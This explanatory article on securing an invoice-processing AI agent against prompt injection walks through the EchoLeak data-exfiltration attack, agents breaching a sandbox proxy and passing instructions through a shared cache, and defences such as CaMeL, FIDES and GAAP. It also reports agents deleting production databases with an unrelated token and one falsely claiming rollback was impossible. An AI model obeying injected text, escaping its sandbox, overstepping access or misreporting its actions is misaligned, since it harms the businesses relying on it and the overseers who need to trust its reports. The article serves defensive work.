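A supplier who can't log in to a company's accounting system may still be able to change its records if an agent with access reads the supplier's documents and follows instructions in them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses authority granted by one party on behalf of another that has none. The accounting system accepts the change because the agent's key is valid, and it can't detect that the instruction came from a supplier's PDF.

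OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells security teams that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised, and that they also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. CoSAI wants every action tied to a particular person, operation, record and condition, and wants authority to shrink with each delegation.

Many agents instead have the same access rights as the person using them. In IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential*, Dominik Angerer, the head of the software company Storyblok, says that most people he knows log the agent in as themselves. An accounts clerk may have the right to export the whole supplier table or see salary payments without ever having done either. These unused rights did little harm while only the clerk had them, but once the agent has them too, anyone who can mislead it with an invoice can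 use them.

The token's lifetime also matters. The company destroys each microVM after one invoice, but the next one uses the same token. A token that lasts a year covers about 120,000 invoices and every order behind them. If the clerk who created it moves to payroll, the agent may gain access to payroll without anyone deciding it should. A token that gives access only to order 7731 and expires after ten minutes would restore much of the isolation the company had in the test.

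Connections also combine to give the agent abilities that nobody approved. The finance department may agree to let the agent read supplier records, and the IT department may agree to let it send email. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send one supplier's bank details to another. Jing and colleagues point out that a single tool call can look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe. A proxy that examines one request at a time will allow both the record read and the email.

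Willison blames part of this risk on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. But a single connector can create it alone, as with an official GitHub connector he describes that could read problem reports from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

Outsiders write much of what a company stores as supplier names, order notes, customer complaints and shared mailbox messages. Because these records sit behind the company's login, the company can easily mistake them for trusted ones. To decide whether an agent processes untrustworthy input, the company should ask who can add text to a store rather than who can open it.

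### EchoLeak: from a received email to internal files

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but in 2025 researchers at Aim Labs got data out of it by sending one email from outside (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

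The email contained instructions that looked like ordinary business text. It did nothing until an employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search then retrieved the email and internal material into the same context. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the researchers' server without the employee having to open the email or click on anything.

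Four controls stood in the way:

| Control | What it should have done | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside addresses from answers | It overlooked some of the ways to write a link or image |
| List of sites from which the browser may load images | Block the researchers' server | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
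| Source references | Show the employee where an answer came from | The email told its reader not to refer to it |

Each control had its own flaw, but they all had to compensate for Copilot's design, which gave the model the employee's full reading rights and put a stranger's email in the same context as the company's internal files. Ravia calls this a scope violation, because untrusted text made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges for whoever starts it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

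Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. According to Ravia, customers couldn't have prevented the attack by changing a setting. His company was selling protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's repair supports his claim.

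*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's work in some situations, though Copilot may then miss relevant information. The paper recommends labelling external text and telling the model never to obey it. This is the weakest of its proposals, since prompts of that kind failed against adaptive attacks in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Keeping outside email and internal files in separate contexts doesn't depend on the model obeying such prompts.

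Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main difference was that EchoLeak required no action from the user.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a review of its tools would have found private data and outside text but no way to send data out. The employee's browser provided one. When the invoice company checks for these three elements, it therefore has to include every program that displays, forwards or imports the agent's output.

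### Would a stronger sandbox be enough?

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) begins with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their only permitted route out was a proxy for downloading software packages. By late May they had found a series of previously unknown flaws in the proxy, and they soon used it as a shared message board. An OpenAI team saw one of the posts but did not act until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. The team then rebuilt the machine without repairing a known flaw in its kernel. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

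Better isolation would have helped with much of this. OpenAI could have patched the kernel, used a simpler proxy and responded to the first alarm. An invoice company should do the same, because every service on its allowlist is software an agent might break into.

Agents can pass instructions to each other through any shared store that some can write to and others can read. This channel is hard to remove because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the store. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these changed what the recipients did. He thinks that email, Slick or shared documents in place of the cache would supply the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one system to the next. OpenAI has found that models will pass on self-replicating injections, though Green knows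 of no case outside the laboratory. If the invoice agent can email suppliers whose own agents read the mail, it could help spread such a worm even if every sandbox stays intact.

The proxy could inspect the content of each call as well as its destination, and refuse any payment that exceeds the order or goes to an account not on file. Such rules would stop many of the attacks described here, and the company should have them. But they depend on knowledge of orders and suppliers, so the finance department has to write them, and a better virtual machine doesn't make them more complete. They also can't distinguish a supplier who really has changed banks from a fraudster.

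## Separate the reading of documents from the power to act

Splitting the invoice agent's work between two sessions keeps the supplier's text away from the payment tool. Several published designs develop this idea by controlling what passes between the part that reads and the part that acts.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

This problem looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a supplier's name. If the program pastes the entry into its own command, the database carries out both. Web developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command.

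Prompt injection has no such cure, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database processes commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so there is no difference to enforce. Detectors, special training and marks around outside text are attempts to add one afterwards. They make attacks harder, but an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

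David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants ordinary software to limit what it can do. He repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier may send the company a bill but may not edit its supplier records, so a model that has read the supplier's PDF shouldn't be able to edit them either. He adds that if a company can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

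### Let the reader return only typed fields

The simplest design gives the invoice to a reader model that has no tools. The model returns a record with an order number, an amount, a bank account and a document type, which must be "invoice", "credit note" or "other". The software running the model enforces this format through constrained decoding, which blocks any piece of text that would break it. Ordinary code then checks the values against the company's records.

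A hostile supplier can still supply false values, as it could on a web form with the same four fields.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for batches, called map-reduce. In its example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If the agent reads every file itself, instructions in one hostile file can make it open others and send them to an attacker. Instead, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending an invoice. The step that emails the files must not read their contents, or the same attack becomes possible again.

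Strict types can also cause errors. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to add up the prices on a web page and return a number. The site had returned an error page, so the model answered $0. Every field in the invoice record therefore needs a "can't tell" value, and any invoice with that value should go to a clerk.

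### Fix the plan before reading the invoice

An agent can also choose its tool calls before it reads any outside text. For an invoice, the plan might be to read the file, look up the order and prepare the payment. Editing a supplier record isn't in the plan, so the software blocks that call whatever the invoice contains.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute and show its limit with an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or trigger a second email, but it can change what the email says. Similarly, a hostile invoice can't add a tool call, but it can change the amount in the payment call.

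A fixed plan also has to cover cases that the agent can only recognise by reading the document, such as a credit note, which needs different steps from an invoice. The plan can include a branch for each document type, with its steps fixed beforehand, and the reader's typed answer determines which branch runs. Anything unexpected goes to a clerk.

### Use two models and pass references between them

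Willison proposed the two-model pattern in April 2023 and called it Dual LLM. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never sees outside text. A separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text.

When a task requires the bank account number from an invoice, the privileged model sends the quarantined model a request to extract it and gets back only a reference, such as ACCOUNT_1. The privileged model can use this reference in a tool call, and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, inserts the number when the call runs. The invoice text never enters the privileged model's context, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't change that model's plan.

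The pattern protects the choice of actions, but not the values behind the references. If the quarantined model follows an instruction hidden in a document and stores a fraudster's account as ACCOUNT_1, the payment goes to the fraudster.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six patterns in all. Applied to invoices, they compare as follows:

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile invoice can still do |
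| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model turns a clerk's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't read invoices either |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns a restricted answer | Misstate its own contents |
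| Dual LLM | A privileged model works with references to text it can't see | Put a false value behind a reference |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before reading | Put a false value in a variable |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model sees the results | Influence the answer, because this pattern protects against hostile requests |

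### One payment through CaMeL

CaMeL is a code-then-execute design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. The privileged model converts the request into a program in a Python-like language, and an interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, the interpreter tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy, a short Python function that allows or refuses the call.

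For the request "process invoice 5512", the program could look like this:

```
invoice  = read_invoice(5512)
fields   = quarantined_model("order, amount, account", invoice)
order    = get_order(fields.order)
supplier = get_supplier(order.supplier)
if fields.account == supplier.account:
    prepare_payment(order, supplier.account, fields.amount)
else:
    ask_clerk(5512)
```

The company's policy allows `prepare_payment` only if the account came from the supplier table and the amount does not exceed what is still open on the order. If either condition fails, the invoice goes to a clerk.

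Suppose the company receives a genuine invoice for €4,180, and then the same invoice with hidden instructions for the model to replace the supplier's account on file and report a total of €8,360.

| Step | Genuine invoice | Invoice with hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The privileged model writes the program | It sees only the request | It writes the same program, because it hasn't seen the invoice |
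| The interpreter reads the invoice | It tags the text as coming from the supplier | It applies the same tag to all the text, including the hidden part |
| The quarantined model extracts the fields | Order 7731, €4,180 and the printed account | Order 7731, €8,360 and the printed account, but it has no tool for editing the account on file |
| The interpreter looks up the order and supplier | €4,180 is open, and the table returns the account on file | The same |
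| The program compares the accounts | They match | They match |
| The policy checks the payment | It allows €4,180 | It refuses €8,360 |
| Result | A payment waits for approval | A clerk receives the invoice |

The policy also guards against a badly written program. If the privileged model had put `fields.account` in the payment line and left out the comparison, the program would have tried to pay the account on a forged invoice. The policy would have blocked the payment because the account value came from the invoice.

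The tags for permitted readers limit what the agent can send to each recipient. For example, an email asking a supplier about a price can't include a competitor's price from another order, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader of that price.

The interpreter checks each call's policy only when that call is about to run, so earlier calls have already taken effect. If a program closes an order and the interpreter then blocks the payment, the order stays closed. The program should therefore make the payment before any changes that depend on it.

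### Label everything the agent reads

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks data through a program. FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft, applies the technique to an agent that still chooses its next step after each result (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result.

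Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes a message from Marco and one from Priya with sales figures that Marco isn't yet allowed to see. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. An answer based on both is therefore restricted to Alex, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

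FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies:

- An action with serious consequences may run only if the decision to take it and the values in it are trusted.
- Data may go to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read it.

Under the first policy, an agent that reads an invoice directly can no longer pay it, because the supplier's text has made the agent's whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the agent can query through a quarantined model. The label on each answer includes its type. Because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit and free text can carry any instruction, the company can let a payment depend on the former but not the latter.

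#### What the policies did to task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent, each with and without policy checks. The table shows tasks completed without any attacks, and successful attacks in a separate run. The averages weight the four environments equally.

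| | Banking tasks completed | Average of all environments | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent, no checks | 98.8% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.5% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 65.0% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 52.5% | 50.0% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack that counted, but the protected agent completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected one. Many failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks most banking actions. An agent that pays bills from files has the same problem, which typed fields can avoid. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the tested version because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

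The zeros also need some qualification, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in advance, but a real company has to work out which fields an outsider can write to. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, which can matter a lot when a manager relies on a summary.

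GPT-4o often confused the names of variables or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. But a newer model doesn't always help. Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 for CaMeL's results.

### Ask before private data leaves

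The environment that Stanley and colleagues built, called GAAP, concentrates on keeping private data private. It doesn't trust the model, the prompt or the documents:

1. The agent writes a plan in a small instruction language, using names such as "date of birth" instead of the private values.
2. An interpreter runs the plan, inserts the values and tracks where they go.
3. Before each tool call, it checks whether the user has allowed this item to go to this recipient.
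4. If the user hasn't decided yet, it asks, and it normally remembers the answer.
5. It logs every disclosure, so that it can recognise data that comes back later.

The log lets GAAP track private data across tasks. For example, if the agent gives an airline the user's passport number on Monday and forwards the airline's confirmation to a friend on Tuesday, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the number and checks whether the friend is allowed to have it.

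GAAP also lets the agent see some results and write a new plan, with the old tags carried over. CaMeL writes its program only once. Stanley and colleagues think this is why it completed none of the tasks when AgentDyn's researchers tested it on their benchmark, where tasks often require steps that the request doesn't mention.

GAAP's guarantee depends on the user making sensible decisions and keeping private data out of the prompt, and on someone correctly describing what each tool does with the data it receives. The guarantee covers only confidentiality, so it doesn't rule out a hidden instruction making the agent pay twice without revealing anything new. The invoice company would still need rules for payments.

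In tests with 20 tasks and seven kinds of attack, GAAP allowed no unauthorised disclosure. The researchers also tested a second model that judged each tool call, and Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the policy. Five of the seven attacks worked against each of these defences on at least some tasks. GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and about 10 per cent fewer on AgentDyn.

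### What the protection costs

Stanley and colleagues also measured the model fees for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. The monthly figures below assume that processing an invoice costs as much as the average AgentDojo task.

| | Model | Cost of 97 tasks | Cost of 10,000 invoices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.68 | $690 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5 | $12.38 | $1,280 |
| GAAP | GPT-5.6 Sol | $21.96 | $2,260 |

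CaMeL looks cheaper than GAAP only because it ran on GPT-5, which costs less per token than Sol. At Sol's prices, its tokens would cost about $39, almost six times the cost of the unprotected agent. CaMeL also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP or the unprotected agent. The comparison is rough because it comes from the team that built GAAP and the models differ.

GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. At those rates, processing 10,000 invoices one at a time would take 522 hours instead of 78. A company can process several at once, so the delay matters more when someone is waiting for an answer than in an overnight batch.

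*ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters. CaMeL may have to write a program, rewrite it after an error and call the quarantined model several times. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers must also describe what each tool returns, because CaMeL writes the code that handles the result before seeing one. They write this description once for each tool and update it when the tool changes.

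These costs are small compared with clerks' wages. The drop in completed tasks is more serious, because every invoice the agent can't finish goes back to a clerk.

### A false value in the right field

Suppose a supplier delivers 300 of the 400 boxes on order 7731 and sends an invoice that shows €3,135. Hidden text in the invoice makes the reader return €4,180, the price of all 400. The amount has the right type and the plan doesn't change. CaMeL's policy allows the payment because the order still has €4,180 open, so the company overpays by €1,045.

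Checking that €4,180 appears in the invoice doesn't help, because the hidden text can include it. The company has to compare the amount with the warehouse's delivery record, or have a second reader extract the amount from an image of the page, where white text doesn't show. Checking the delivery record also catches a supplier who openly bills for boxes it never sent.

Stanley and colleagues saw a similar failure without an injection. In one plan, the quarantined model had to find the latest email about resetting a password. It picked one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that sender's address without further checks.

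### Free text, policy work and approval requests

For contract summaries, which need free text, the designs can stop the summary from triggering a payment, but they can't ensure that it is complete. Costa and colleagues mention an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Their system would still deliver that summary, because by default they treat answers to the user as having no serious consequences.

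The company can replace part of the summary with questions that have a fixed set of answers. For each clause on the company's list, the reader returns "present", "absent" or "can't tell", along with a page number that someone can check quickly. A hidden instruction can still make the reader wrongly report a clause as absent, so a person has to look for the important clauses in the original.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing tools, but for each tool a developer has to describe the output, write a function that passes on the labels, and write or choose a policy. Ten tools would need 30 pieces, and a software update could make any of them wrong.

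Labels are easy to get wrong. GitHub's connector labels files from private code repositories as trusted, which may be reasonable for code written by colleagues. If an invoice company labeled everything in its accounting system as trusted, that would include order notes copied from suppliers' PDFs.

When a policy blocks something useful, many systems ask a person to approve it. GAAP made 3.8 requests per task without a memory of earlier answers and 1.5 with one. For one task, the memory cut the number of requests from 57 to 7. Even at 1.5 per invoice, staff would answer 15,000 requests a month. The number should fall as suppliers and data recur, but the company would do better to write policies that let ordinary invoices through and require approval only for payments and real exceptions.

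### What companies can use now

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar claimed that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and added that no version of CaMeL was ready for production. The article was online by mid-May 2026, and SC Media carried the text in August.

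Part of this was out of date by August. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published by Microsoft on 20 May, announced that Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES and a quarantined model. Developers have to switch on the feature, which Microsoft calls experimental. The framework then hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default.

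The framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label leaves a gap in the protection. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default. For now, the invoice company should refuse to start the agent if any tool lacks a label.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support for information-flow labels, which must be turned on in its settings. It covers selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support other connectors. A widely available toolkit now includes the two-model pattern, and one agent product supports labels, but neither technique is standard. Microsoft's announcements don't include a production version of CaMeL, and they don't change the other vendors' products on McKerchar's list.

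The invoice company doesn't have to wait for them. Its invoices nearly all follow the same steps, so a developer can write the program from the CaMeL example once and use a model only to read the fields. This removes the privileged model and the cost and errors of planning each invoice separately. The finance department can review the program and its payment rules before the first live invoice. CaMeL's flexibility is more useful when requests vary, such as when staff ask an assistant to find a contract, compare it with earlier ones and email the result.

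## Connect in stages and decide when to stop

The invoice agent now has a fixed program and payment rules that the finance department has reviewed. It is ready to process its first live invoice, but the company still has to decide whether to let it.

### Whether to connect at all

In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One scenario resembles the invoice company's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the agent's trusted identity. The agencies also ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including eliminating the work. For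 invoices, that could mean getting the largest suppliers to send structured data files, which accounting software can import without a language model.

The evidence for supervised use on sensitive files comes mostly from medicine. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers worked with or without a language model in the record system. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. The difference was not significant, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the model. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a model that runs on site at a European university hospital, inside its record system. In a one-month pilot,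 64 per cent of the 28 physicians used it every day.

However, many errors got through despite supervision. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, although a clinician was in charge each time.

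The agencies assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and that testing cannot yet rule this out, so they consider it safest to limit which tasks agents are given. Supporters of supervised use assume that a competent person checks each output before it has any effect. In the medical studies the model could only advise, so they provide little evidence about an agent that makes payments on its own. The agencies' position is not absolute, because their guidance also recommends phased deployment and human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only harmless work.

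The company can reasonably connect the agent for stationery invoices if staff approve its payments, because a clerk can check each one against an order. A hospital or personnel department can tolerate fewer errors. It should connect the agent only if it can keep the files on machines it controls and have someone check the original document before each important decision.

### Five stages for the invoice agent

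The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly proposes shadow runs for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance.

| Stage | New permission | Evidence needed to enter | What to monitor | What sends it back a stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
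| 1. Shadow run | Copies of each day's real invoices, with last night's export of the orders | The pass rule from the sandbox test | Differences from what the clerks paid, by field and supplier | A forbidden attempt, a leaked marker, or costlier errors than the clerks make |
| 2. Live reading | Read-only queries to a replica, for one order and its supplier | 10,000 invoices in the shadow run with no wrong account | Records read per invoice, and errors from outdated data | A query for an unrelated order |
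| 3. Proposed payments | Drafts in the live system, which only staff can release | Another 10,000 invoices with no wrong account | Corrections by staff, and invoices that produced no result | A wrong account in a draft, or staff who approve planted errors |
| 4. Automatic payments under limits | Payments to known suppliers, up to €200 each and €5,000 in 24 hours | 30,000 live invoices with no wrong account, and successful recovery drills | Every payment, the next working day | A payment to a wrong account, or a day without checks |
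| 5. Wider limits | Higher limits, raised one at a time | Three months at stage 4 without a serious error | The same, plus how long errors take to surface | An error that took longer to find than planned |

In the shadow run, the system copies each incoming invoice into the sandbox, where the agent prepares a payment in the stand-in payment service. The clerks process the original as usual and can't see the agent's result. The next day, a program compares the agent's result with the clerks', and someone other than the clerks examines the differences. These are real invoices, so the contract with the model provider and the deletion date apply from the first day.

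A replica is a continuously updated copy of the live database, and the agent's login can't change it. This protects the accounts from accidental edits, but every price in the replica is real, so the company should let the agent query only the order named on the invoice and the matching supplier.

At stage 3, the agent creates drafts in the live accounting system. Its login has no permission to release them, so a hidden instruction can't make it bypass approval. The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval.

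A month in each of the first three stages produces the 30,000 results that the pass rule requires for payments without human approval. If the company changes the model, the agent returns to the shadow run and the count restarts.

The company should monitor for work the agent never did as well as for wrong payments. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents in public-service scenarios, found that the near-term risk was omitted work and documents that contradict the records. Every morning, a program should therefore list the invoices that arrived but led to neither a draft nor a question for a clerk.

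### What happened in silent trials

Hospitals call a shadow run a silent trial. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Boston, using an agent system that checks doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. For each side effect, the system records its severity, whether the doctor attributes it to the drug, and how certain the doctor is.

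The team first tested the system on 263 old notes that experts had labelled. For current side effects it scored 0.92 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses events or reports false ones. From May to July 2025, the system processed 884 new notes in near real time, and staff compared its answers with human review. The score fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier one because they also include the attribution and certainty labels. The system's severity grades matched the human review completely in 62 per cent of the notes.

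Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to changes in the documents. The live notes were written years later, used different templates and described a wider range of cases. The team had also refined its instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with one of the six conditions. An invoice company that builds its templates around a few large suppliers should expect a similar fall.

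*The silent trial* describes an older case with a larger drop. A model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants fell from a score of 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in live testing on two new groups of patients. The clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so the bad ones didn't affect anyone's treatment.

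Silent trials have no standard design to copy. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by Adelaide University found large differences in how hospitals run these trials and what they measure. The invoice company's trial should at least include a month-end and report results separately for each supplier, because a good average can hide a layout that the agent always misreads.

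### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI coding service Replit. Its agent deleted his production database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work.

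An agent doing development work had been able to reach live data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones automatically, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit (2025) later introduced a seven-day period in which it can restore deleted databases.

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent searched for another one and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume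 at Railway, the hosting company. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. This happened on a Friday. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

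Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms the main points. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. The deletion also made the backups appear unavailable.

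Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. Either way, the token Crane had created to manage web addresses could also delete a production database.

Railway already knew that its interface worked differently from its website. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee tells another customer that the 48-hour window doesn't cover deletions through the interface. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the window now covers them.

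When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but a model can write a plausible explanation that isn't the real cause. Replit's agent was even wrong about whether a rollback would work. After an incident, the company should rely on the connected system's logs and on recovery steps it has tested itself.

### Limits that the accounting system enforces

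Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the connected system has to enforce the limits. The invoice agent first needs its own login, so that an administrator can tell its actions from the clerks' in the logs and block it without blocking anyone else. The agencies also want credentials for high-impact actions to be issued only when needed. A separate program can issue a short-lived token for each order, so a copy left in a file would have expired by the time another agent found it.

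The accounting system should also refuse any payment that exceeds the per-invoice limit or would push the day's total over the daily limit. If the vendor's software can't do this, the company can put a small payment service in front of it and give the agent a login only to that service. The agent must not be able to change the limits.

Approved payments should wait before they go to the bank. A bill due in 30 days can easily wait two days, during which a clerk can cancel the payment with one click.

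Changes to records should be reversible. When someone edits an order, the system should keep the old version, and when someone deletes a supplier, it should only hide the record at first. The company has to test this through the interface the agent uses, because the clerks' screens may have protections the interface lacks, as happened at Railway. The recovery period should also be longer than any time when nobody is watching. For example, a 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before staff return on Monday.

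The company should keep backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open. Before stage 4 and every three months after that, it should restore a backup on an isolated machine and check that the ledger balances, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

The stop switch should end the agent's process, block its login, revoke its tokens and freeze every payment it has ordered that hasn't yet gone to the bank. Ending the process alone isn't enough because payments may already be in the queue. Anyone on duty in the accounts department should be allowed to use the switch without asking first. Some events, such as an attempt to edit a supplier record, should trigger it automatically. The team should test it with a queue of synthetic payments and measure how long it takes.

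### How much the agent can lose

If the agent can pay at most €5,000 a day, and someone detects a failure within two days, the company can lose at most €10,000:

maximum loss = daily limit × days until detection

The limit must apply to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, a failure that begins late on Monday can use up the limits for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday within the two days, and the loss could reach €15,000.

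Delaying payments reduces the loss further. If each payment waits a day, the second day's payments are still in the queue when someone discovers the problem, so at most €5,000 has been paid out, and a two-day wait means no money has been paid out by then.

These figures depend on somebody detecting the failure within two days. A supplier that hasn't been paid may not complain for a month, and by then the loss could be €150,000. The company therefore needs a program that compares every payment with the order, the delivery record and an older copy of the supplier's account number. A clerk has to check the mismatches the same day. The agent shouldn't pay automatically at weekends, when no clerk is there.

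The limit doesn't cover money that the regular payment run sends to an altered supplier account, so the agent shouldn't get permission to edit supplier records at any stage.

If the small bills average €50, a €5,000 daily limit covers 100 a day, or 2,100 in a month with 21 working days, and staff still have to approve the other 7,900 invoices. If all 10,000 invoices average €1,000, the agent would need a limit of about €480,000 per working day to cover them, and an undetected failure could cost €960,000 in two days. Most companies should probably keep human approval for large invoices permanently.

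### A leak can't be rolled back

A clerk can restore an old order, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but restoring a backup can't undo a leak once a supplier has read a competitor's prices. Daily limits also work badly against leaks, because a single email can contain the whole supplier table.

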